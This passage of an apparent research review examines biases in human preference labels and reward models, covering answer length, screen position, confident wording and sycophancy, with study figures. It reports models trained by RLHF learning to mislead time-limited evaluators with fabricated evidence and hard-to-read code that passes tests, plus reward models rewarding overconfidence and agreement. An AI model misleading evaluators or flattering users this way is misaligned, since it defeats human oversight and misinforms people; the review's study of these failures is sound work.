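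The ratings also show that a lower β alone cannot account for the crowd workers' choices. Their ratings are closer together overall than the experts', as noisier choices would produce. But a lower β would shrink every gap by the same factor, and these gaps did not shrink equally. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points with the crowd and 133 with the experts. Adding major errors to a long answer lowered its rating by 66 points with the crowd and 270 with the experts. The crowd workers were therefore almost as sensitive to length as the experts, but only about a quarter as sensitive to major errors.

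The expert ratings are rough because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, but a fourfold difference in sensitivity to errors is still large.

The crowd workers probably missed the errors because they didn't check the facts, rather than noticing the errors and forgiving them. Wu and Aji also asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, the crowd workers rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with major errors 955. Workers who had noticed the errors would presumably have marked those answers down when asked only about accuracy. If they didn't check the facts, the longer answer's extra detail counted in its favor whether or not it was true.

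### When preferring the longer answer is reasonable

Longer answers are often better because they contain more information. An answer that gives five causes of a war, for example, is usually better than one that gives two. Hu and colleagues regard information as the main factor in how people judge quality, and length as only a surface factor.

Annotators may also be following instructions. Wu and Aji asked them to consider "level of detail", and note that they would expect this criterion to favor longer answers. The preference is also hard to attribute only to carelessness, because their experts, who were much better at catching errors, preferred the longer of two correct answers about as strongly as the crowd workers did. When asked about helpfulness alone, the experts put the longer correct answer 229 points ahead, compared with 62 points for the crowd.

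People may prefer a longer answer because it is more complete, but the preference is a bias if it persists when the extra text is repetitive, irrelevant or false. Researchers can test for this bias by padding an answer, or by putting errors into the longer one, and checking whether people still prefer the longer answer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' annotators mostly rejected the padded answers, while Wu and Aji's crowd workers preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones. Both results would make sense if people want information but don't verify it. The bias would then be toward text that looks informative, and length would matter because it usually makes an answer look that way. This would also explain why the bias is hard to see in ordinary data, where the longer answer often really is more informative.

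Length is also a less reliable sign of substance in model-written text than in human writing. Kapur and colleagues measured how specific each description was by checking how well an image-matching program could use it to pick out the right photograph from 5,000. Longer descriptions were more specific when people wrote them, but not when the model did. Telling the model to be as concise as possible made its descriptions shorter and, if anything, slightly more specific. These results come from one small model describing photographs, but they suggest that annotators who have learned from human writing that more words mean more content may be applying that rule to text where it no longer holds.

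An answer can be too long even when everything in it is true and relevant. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 as the judge preferred a very long discussion, while people preferred a much shorter answer. The right length depends on what the user needs, and annotators may be poorly placed to judge that. They are paid to read both answers to the end, whereas a user who wants a quick yes or no loses time with every extra paragraph.

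Removing every effect of length would therefore be a mistake. One widely used statistical correction estimated a win rate of 35% for GPT-4's concise answers, although people had chosen them only 11% of the time. Hu and colleagues count this gap against the correction, but they assume that the human choices were right, and the dispute is over whether those choices gave length too much credit. The difference matters to developers, who would conclude from the raw votes that concise answers are very poor but from the corrected rate that they are only a bit worse than average.

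Lists raise a similar question, because people chose them when the wording was meant to be otherwise the same. This looks like a bias if formatting is treated as an irrelevant change, but a list can help readers by being easier to scan. The preference is harder to defend when an answer needs to make a connected argument, because lists tend to omit the reasoning that links the points. The experiment used short, single-sentence questions, many of which probably suit a list.

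### What training does to the preference

Reward models differ from people most clearly on the counterfactual pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the Skywork data. On average, the models chose the lengthened answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. People and reward models largely agreed on lists, which the reward models chose 89.5% of the time.

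Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. On average, people slightly disfavored these features while the reward model favored them, so the common description of reward models as exaggerating human preferences is not quite right here.

The training data explain only part of this. In Skywork comparisons where only one answer had jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, so a reward model could have learned to treat jargon as a mark of quality. Jargon probably appeared alongside real expertise there, whereas in the experiment it appeared alone and people disliked it. The training data explain less about length, because length had about the same correlation with people's choices in the training sample as in the experiment, where people tended to reject the longer answer. The reward models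 may have picked up their preference from the language models they were built on, but the study did not test this.

AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices with the human ones in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had picked the longer answer, but much less often with those who had picked the shorter one. Replacing the annotators with GPT-4 would have strengthened the preference for length in the data.

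Optimization can then magnify the effect of even a very weak preference. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 to an answer's score for every token. If two otherwise equal answers differ by four tokens, as in HH-RLHF, the longer one's predicted win rate rises from 50% to 50.2%, too small a change to notice. But if a language model learns during training to write 300 extra tokens, the bonus grows to 0.6 and the predicted win rate to about 65%.

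Park and colleagues observed a similar effect with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. An answer's implicit score depends on how much more likely training has made it. They trained a small language model on HH-RLHF and on the Reddit summaries. The chosen answers in these datasets were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Stronger optimization produced longer answers. On HH-RLHF, most of the growth came early, with answers nearly doubling in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

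The implicit scores had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, but length explained between 30% and 46% of the variation in scores on answers that the trained models wrote. A developer who checked for length bias using only the original comparisons would have missed it. The study used small models and only two datasets, so the doubling may not be typical of current systems, which may also penalize length during training.

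Some of the improvement from this kind of training is real. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of a model called Tülu 2 before and after DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. Training made the answers about 40 to 45% longer and raised the win rate against the standard reference by 4.7 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on the model's size. Against references of similar length, the gains were 3.2 to 7.0 points, so between two thirds and five sixths of the improvement remained.

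### Retraining a reward model against the features

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the unwanted preferences by adding counterfactual pairs to the training data. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They then paired the rewritten answer with the original chosen answer, which was still labeled as preferred. Because the feature appeared only in the rejected answer, these pairs trained the reward model against rewarding it.

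This took between 500 and 1,000 new examples per feature. For lists and jargon, the researchers mixed in 250 ordinary comparisons from a public chatbot site to keep the training data from becoming too artificial. They then trained the existing reward models further on the resulting data.

Averaged over the five features, the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The average hides large differences between features:

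| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. For length, the retrained models chose the longer answer less often, by about 15 points, but this barely improved their agreement with people on individual pairs. A reward model can choose the longer answer as often as people do and still choose it in the wrong cases, because the right choice depends on whether the extra text is worth having. The retrained models did not learn to judge this from the new training examples, since the longer answer lost in every one of them.

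The same limitation probably explains the result for lists. The reward models already chose lists about as often as people did, so training them to disfavor lists moved them away from human judgments. The researchers had decided in advance that all five features were faults, but their own annotators disagreed with them about lists.

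## Position on the screen

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears, such as on the left or second in a list. Most studies of people find a small bias, and they disagree about its direction. AI judges often show a much larger one.

### Slot share and flip rate

Researchers measure position bias in two ways. The slot share is the percentage of choices that go to one position, or slot. In a swap test, the two answers trade places, and the flip rate is the percentage of pairs for which the choice changes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists similar measures for AI judges under the names "preference fairness" and "position consistency".

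The two can give very different impressions of the same person. Suppose three annotators each judge 100 pairs in both orders:

| Annotator | Same answer twice | Left slot twice | Right slot twice | Left slot's share | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Drawn to the left | 70 | 30 | 0 | 65% | 30% |

The guessing annotator changes half of the choices without favoring either slot. Picking the left slot twice or the right slot twice counts as a flip, but the two kinds of flip cancel out in the slot share. The third annotator flips less often than the guesser but is the only one who favors one slot.

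If an annotator's choice flips when two answers swap positions, the swap may not be the cause. A flip rate needs to be compared with how often people change their minds anyway. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, an unbiased annotator who judges the same pair twice, independently, will change their choice 47% of the time if the reward gap is 0.5, and 21% of the time if it is 2. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The figure was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had first had a slight preference.

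Slot share has a different weakness. If each pair appears in only one order, a lean toward the left could mean that the better answers were on the left. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proved that showing both orders separates the effect of position from the quality of the answers, provided that position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Suppose answer A wins 73% of the time on the left and 50% on the right. The log-odds are about 1 and 0. Their average, 0.5, is A's real advantage, and half their difference, also 0.5, is the pull of the left slot. The 73% figure alone would show only that the two add up to 1. The proof concerns AI judges, but the arithmetic is the same for people.

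### Measurements of people

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) reported in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that annotators leaned toward the second answer in a dataset NVIDIA published. Three to five annotators judged each pair and could not declare a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments. The second answer won 41.6% of the pairs and the first won 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. The remaining pairs averaged to zero because the annotators disagreed. Most of the gap came from weak preferences, with the second answer "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%.

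Wang and colleagues suggested that the answer annotators read last may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Helpfulness ratings of the individual answers fit the explanation based on stronger models, because the second answer had the higher rating in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. But annotators had both answers in front of them when they gave those ratings, so position could have affected the ratings too. Only a swap test could have distinguished between the two explanations.

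The lean nearly vanished in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a follow-up more than four times as large. On a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second answer is much better), the average preference was −0.003, compared with 0.065 in the earlier dataset.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found a larger lean in the opposite direction. Their annotators compared answers in seven languages on five criteria. On every criterion except safety, they chose the first answer in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgments. Only one annotator labeled each pair, without a swap test, so the lean could again reflect which models' answers came first.

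Random placement removes that doubt. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models side by side, in random positions, and then rank them. With no position bias, each position would receive 25% of the top ranks. The first three received 24.1%, 23.2% and 24.1%, while the last received 28.6%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). This is good evidence of a small bias toward the last position, though ranking four conversations is a different task from choosing between two answers.

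*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) is the largest source here that includes a swap test of people. Native speakers of ten Indian languages used their phones to compare answers from 30 models. They could declare a tie, and they explained each choice aloud. The researchers placed each model in both positions equally often and repeated 10% of the pairs with the order flipped. On average, the verdict stayed the same in more than 90% of these repeats, and neither position had a particular advantage.

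Each verdict in that study was the majority vote of three annotators, which can hide individual changes of mind. Leaving ties aside, suppose each annotator independently picks the better answer 86% of the time. The majority will then give the same verdict in both orders about 90% of the time, but a single annotator will do so only about 76% of the time. Since the annotators agreed with one another only moderately, the figure of over 90% probably overstates how consistent each annotator was.

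Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested crowd workers for order effects and two other influences unrelated to an answer's quality. The human study involved 75 workers and 750 pairs for each effect.

| Effect | What counted as biased | People | Random choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Picking the same slot in both orders | 20% | About 25% |
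| Bandwagon | Picking the answer that a made-up majority was said to prefer | 47% | About 25% |
| Distraction | Picking the answer whose author was the subject of an irrelevant remark | 35% | About 25% |

The order figure covers only the slot with the higher rate, so the full flip rate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, and the favored slot's share anywhere from 50% to 60%. Choosing at random would produce about 25% for each slot, so the result is not evidence that people favor either slot.

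The other two results are stronger. For the bandwagon test, the researchers added a sentence such as "85% believe that System Star is better." For the distraction test, they mentioned that one system liked oranges and apples. People picked the named answer more often than chance, especially when told that others preferred it. GPT-4 scored 0% on both tests, so a judge can ignore such remarks completely.

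### Why the human results disagree

Task difficulty is probably part of the explanation. Position can affect a judgment more when two answers are nearly equal, and HelpSteer2-Preference's lean was concentrated in slight preferences. For AI judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that position bias could almost disappear when one model was much better than the other. PARIKSHA included models that wrote poorly in the languages tested, so many of its pairs probably had an obvious winner or two obviously bad answers, and swapping the answers in such pairs should not change the verdict.

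The rules and the annotators' training also differed. PARIKSHA trained its annotators and let them call close pairs a tie, whereas HelpSteer2-Preference made its annotators choose one answer. Koo and colleagues used crowd workers from Mechanical Turk. Annotators who have to justify each choice aloud may also look more carefully at both answers.

Length could matter because the first answer is harder to remember after reading a long second one. PARIKSHA limited answers to 300 words, while participants in *PRISM-X* ranked whole conversations. Language could matter because it determines reading direction. Kirk and colleagues connect the advantage of the last position, on the right, to how people divide their attention across layouts in left-to-right languages. If that is correct, the advantage might reverse for readers of Urdu, which is read from right to left.

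The number of options also seems to matter. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) studied what happened after Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, began showing tied answers in random order instead of oldest first in August 2009. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random, and the bias toward the top grew with the number of answers on the page. A pairwise comparison has only two options, which may help explain why the human figures are small.

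These explanations are plausible but hard to separate, because the studies differ in most of these respects at once.

### AI judges are often less consistent

In a swap test by Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four AI judges had flip rates between 24% and 53%. The judges compared summaries of news articles that were close in length, and they could not declare a tie. The article came either before or after the summaries. Two of the judges illustrate the range:

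| Judge | Place of the article | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before the summaries | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After the summaries | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before the summaries | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | After the summaries | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 76% of its choices to the first slot when the article came first, but only 41% when the article came last. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favored slot was the one next to the article, so these models don't have a fixed preference for the first answer. When the article came last, GPT-OSS-120b resembled the guessing annotator, since it flipped on nearly a quarter of the pairs but favored neither slot.

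Other recent measurements vary widely. Eight AI judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, had an average swap error of 31.4%, and the best had 24.4%. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges, which changed between 13% and 69% of their verdicts, including changes to or from a tie. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a judge used for political science tasks flipped on fewer than 9% of pairs. When the researchers repeated identical requests, it chose a different winner only 1.4% of the time, so order probably caused most of its flips.

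Newer models are not always less sensitive to order. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), order had almost no effect on GPT-5.6-Terra, but Claude-Sonnet-5 changed its choice for nearly half of the pairs with a clear winner when the order was reversed. The models were choosing which of two attributes to improve, though, not which of two answers was better.

Studies that tested people and AI judges on the same task give the fairest comparison. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played the part of each participant and favored the first position instead of the last. When it also held the conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2%. In Koo and colleagues' study, order affected 15 of the 16 AI judges more than it affected people, and GPT-4 was the exception. In PARIKSHA, though, GPT-4 and people were both over 90% consistent. AI judges are usually more sensitive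 to order than people, but the gap depends on the model and the task. An AI judge's flip rate of 53% therefore can't be used to estimate how often a human annotator would flip.

### When position bias does lasting harm

The earlier calculation showed that a preference for one slot acts mostly like noise if the order is random, but creates a lasting bias if one kind of answer appears in the favored slot more often. If the favored slot adds s to the log-odds and a model's answers occupy it a fraction q of the time, those answers gain roughly (2q − 1)s on average. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second answer won about 53% of the pairs that had a winner. If the answers were otherwise equal and position caused the whole difference, s would be about 0.13. A model that filled the second slot 60% of the time would gain less than 0.03, and one that always filled it would gain 0.13. For DeepSeek-V3.1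 with the article first, the same calculation gives an s of about 1.1, so a fixed order would bias that judge's labels far more.

Putting stronger models in the second slot would therefore not have harmed HelpSteer2-Preference if its annotators had no position bias. If they were biased, the stronger models were rated somewhat higher than their responses deserved.

Careless annotators can also look accurate when the correct answer appears more often in one position. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well language models understand persuasion, the correct answer was second in most of the examples that people saw. Someone who always picked the second option would have scored well. Such problems are hard to find later if the records leave out the order.

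Generative reward models that read two answers side by side can also learn a preference for one position directly from their training labels. When Wang and colleagues trained such a model, they added copies of the comparisons with the answers swapped.

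## Confident wording

Annotators often cannot check a claim, but they can tell how sure it sounds. If they take a firm tone as a sign of knowledge, they may rate an answer higher for its tone and may also overlook its errors.

Annotators can favor confident answers just because they overlook more of the errors in them. Suppose two answers contain equally bad errors, and an error costs an answer 2 points if the annotator notices it. Suppose also that annotators notice 50% of the errors in hedged answers, which express doubt, but only 40% of those in firm ones. At β = 1, the firm answer wins 53.8% of the time, even though nobody prefers its tone. A higher β raises that figure toward 55%. Better checking does help, because the advantage disappears if annotators notice every error.

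### How people use tone

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a trivia game to test how people interpret an AI's tone. The questions were about capital cities that few players would know. The 25 players saw only the opening words of each reply, then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was firm, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it hedged. They relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", as often as on firm ones, so they apparently took the absence of doubt as confidence.

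Relying on tone makes sense if tone tracks accuracy. In a second version of the game, new players saw whole answers and got feedback on each decision. One group, whose AI was firm only when right and hedged only when wrong, chose correctly 97% of the time. For another group, the AI gave five firm but wrong answers in the first 20 questions. Those players relied on 81% of its firm answers during those 20 questions, although only 66% were right.

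A hedge is useful only if it appears on the answers that are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which an AI chose pieces from a written description. People who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong moves. Another group saw a precise description of each chosen piece, plus a hedge whenever the move was wrong. This group accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the correct ones. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, which predicted its errors poorly, did not improve people's decisions.

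### Assertive answers in 2023

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how tone affects annotators, using models such as Llama 2. They first examined what overall quality scores reflect. One group of crowd workers marked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, and another scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

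Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less. This may understate how much people mind an error they notice, because crowd workers also marked the errors, and they missed many. More recently, *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found that people tend to call a summary faithful to its source when most of its sentences are, even if one is wrong.

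To vary the tone, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions. One told the model to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more asked for simple or complex language. Separate groups of crowd workers scored quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex the 1,500 answers were. Because an instruction might change how many errors a model makes, the researchers also checked 300 of the answers carefully themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group reported a factual error, leaving out refusals:

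| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found more errors in those than in the answers written without an instruction. The crowd reported errors at 9% of the researchers' rate for assertive answers and 57% for cautious ones. Complexity barely changed how many errors the crowd reported.

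The researchers' rates are based on only about 60 answers per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

Perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Cautious answers got the lowest scores, and some deserved them, because the instruction to be cautious changed the content as well as the tone. Asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model replied that it didn't know much about that and described ordinary gin instead. The instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. As Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, the correlation doesn't show whether assertiveness makes answers seem better or whether good answers seem more assertive.

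### Varying correctness and tone separately

A preference for firm wording is a bias when it holds whether or not the answer is right. Preferring a firm correct answer to a hedged correct one is reasonable, since the firm answer is more useful. To separate the two, researchers need four versions of each answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gives their ideal ranking, from best to worst: right and firm, right and hedged, wrong and hedged, and wrong and firm. The most revealing comparison is between the two wrong versions, where raters should prefer the hedged one.

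The distinction matters for training. Suppose firm wording adds one point to a model's score when the answer is right and subtracts three when it is wrong. The model then gains from firm wording only if its answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. If firm wording adds a point either way, the model scores highest by never hedging, even when it is guessing.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied errors and tone independently in a study of 800 crowd workers. Each person read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short text. Some explanations were sound, while others had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers randomly gave each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone, using words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Participants rated their agreement and trust on scales from 1 to 7.

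| Tone | Reported an error | Agreed with the verdict | Trusted the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The effect on error reports was statistically significant, but the effects on agreement and trust were not. This supports the idea that a confident tone makes people report fewer errors, but not that they reward the tone itself.

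An indirect effect could easily have been too small to show up in the trust ratings, though. People who missed the error in a flawed explanation gave an average trust rating of 3.12, and those who caught it gave 1.99. If a confident tone made another 10% of people miss the error, average trust would rise by only about 0.1, well within the margin of error.

The table of error reports also seems to combine flawed and sound explanations, since its three rates average 46%, while people reported errors in about 58% of flawed explanations and 15.5% of sound ones. Part of the drop under a confident tone may therefore be fewer false alarms. The study didn't ask anyone to choose between two answers, so it doesn't show how many comparisons tone would change.

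### From annotators to reward models

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same bias in four public preference datasets, at least one of which was partly synthetic. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, so a text with a hedge won about 47% of the time. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). The annotators seem to have slightly disliked doubt without favoring emphatic certainty. Their dislike of doubt may be reasonable, because the hedged texts could have been worse in other ways, which the researchers did not check.

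A reward model trained on these datasets penalized doubt much more strongly. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, with replies that stopped before naming a city. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored −1.86. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies gives the plain reply a 99.7% chance of winning. However, the replies contained no answer, so the reward model could score only their tone, and it might penalize a hedge less in a complete answer.

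In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took complete answers, both chosen and rejected, from a standard test of reward models. They made two copies of each, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, whether or not the answer was good. Language models trained on preferences also gave higher confidence scores than their earlier versions when answering multiple-choice questions.

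Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so annotators may never have seen them. The reward models' preference must have carried over from something else, perhaps from wording. Leng and colleagues reduced this preference by retraining a reward model to favor high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. When they trained a language model with the new reward model, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 6.44 percentage points smaller than with ordinary training, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

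The problem persists in newer reward models. Fein and colleagues tested five, including some of the best on a leading benchmark, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before right and wrong answers. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the right answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6% when they had to pick it over a wrong one. Removing the models' internal signal for hedging reduced the bias in all five.

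AI judges can instead prefer hedged wording. In a dataset where GPT-4V rated answers about images, *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found 1.48 times as many hedging expressions in preferred answers as in rejected ones of similar length. The difference is smaller in the share of answers with at least one hedge, which was 60.6% for preferred answers and 55.5% for rejected ones. The count includes words such as "suggesting", which may introduce an extra inference rather than express doubt.

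A reward model's preference for confidence may also have no effect on training until another part of the training changes. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. The language model's stated confidence did not change at first. When the researchers added a penalty for length, its answers became shorter, but it became more confident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. The penalty had apparently made confident wording a more effective way to increase the reward.

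### Persuasive without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what such training does to the people judging the answers. One language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, or ten to decide whether a program worked. Training made them more likely to approve the models' output, by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, but hardly improved its correctness. The table shows the change from before training to after:

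| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between the two answers. But tone was only part of what changed. The trained reading model's arguments were more consistent, and its fabricated evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. The programming model's code was harder to read but still passed the few tests evaluators wrote.

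A later review of the code, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious problems with the training. In the reading task, the reward models never received the passage, and the language model received only a short piece of it, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When the reviewers gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer language model, training with the Arena-based reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. The reviewers also found that about a third of the programming prompts had been cut short. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two models.

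The error rates that Wen and colleagues report are still good evidence that a model can learn to mislead people who have little time, but they do not show that ordinary RLHF has an effect this large. The reward model had no passage to consult, like an annotator who cannot check a claim, so training could reward only how convincing the argument sounded.

### Experts, crowd workers and judging time

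More careful judges notice more errors, but it is unclear whether this is because of skill, effort or time. Wu and Aji's experts were about four times as sensitive to major errors as their crowd workers. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the "experts" were the researchers, who had no stated expertise in the subjects of the answers and probably checked more carefully. The crowd workers were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by their pay, they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

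Wen and colleagues' evaluators were experienced readers or Python programmers who earned more for correct judgments, yet the readers were wrong about four times in ten even before the model's training. The evaluators' effort did not drop after the training. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers' time rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds.

The correct answers to the reading questions came from people with no time limit, which suggests that time matters, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill. In Park, Deng and colleagues' study, leaving out the fastest responses did not change how often people reported errors, so haste alone probably doesn't explain why people missed errors there. Extra time is most likely to help annotators who can check a claim, for example with a search engine or an AI-written critique.

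## Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they think muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and asks whether this is true. An annotator then compares two answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. The annotator may pick the agreeing answer because they believe the same myth, or because they find it more supportive despite knowing it is wrong, and the recorded choice is the same either way.

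Clearer instructions might help an annotator who wants to be kind to the user, but an annotator who shares the user's mistake needs a way to check the facts.

When the user is right, the answer that agrees with them is usually better, so a general preference for agreement is not evidence of sycophancy.

### How often agreement wins

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labeled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether they matched the user's views. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature mattered to people's choices, with the others held fixed.

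Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of the annotators' choices. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24 at β = 1. Truthful answers also won more often.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. But its main feature, agreement with the user, covers false beliefs, true beliefs and matters of taste alike. For example, an answer that respects a user's dislike of mushrooms is better because it matches their preferences.

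*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases. It used a language model to rate how far each answer went along with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit validation, and to label whether the user's claim was valid. The model agreed with human labels about 92% of the time. The paper applied this method to HH-RLHF, votes from the Arena website, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. The last column of the table leaves out ties.

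| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreeable answers is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the simple claim that annotators teach models to flatter. On valid factual claims, for example, the preferred answer was more agreeable by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Arena.

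In the Arena votes, however, the margin was 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, which was larger than the margins for valid claims. The margin for such claims was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These margins don't control for length or other qualities, but a difference this large between datasets suggests that the results depend heavily on who judges and what instructions they follow.

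In the counterfactual pairs made by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the sycophantic version only about half the time. This doesn't contradict the regression, because with 100 pairs a true rate of 56% would be hard to tell from 50%. The pairs also tested something narrower. In the published example, the sycophantic answer praises the user's "insightful question" about exercise but endorses no false belief. The annotators hadn't written the questions, so the praise was for someone else.

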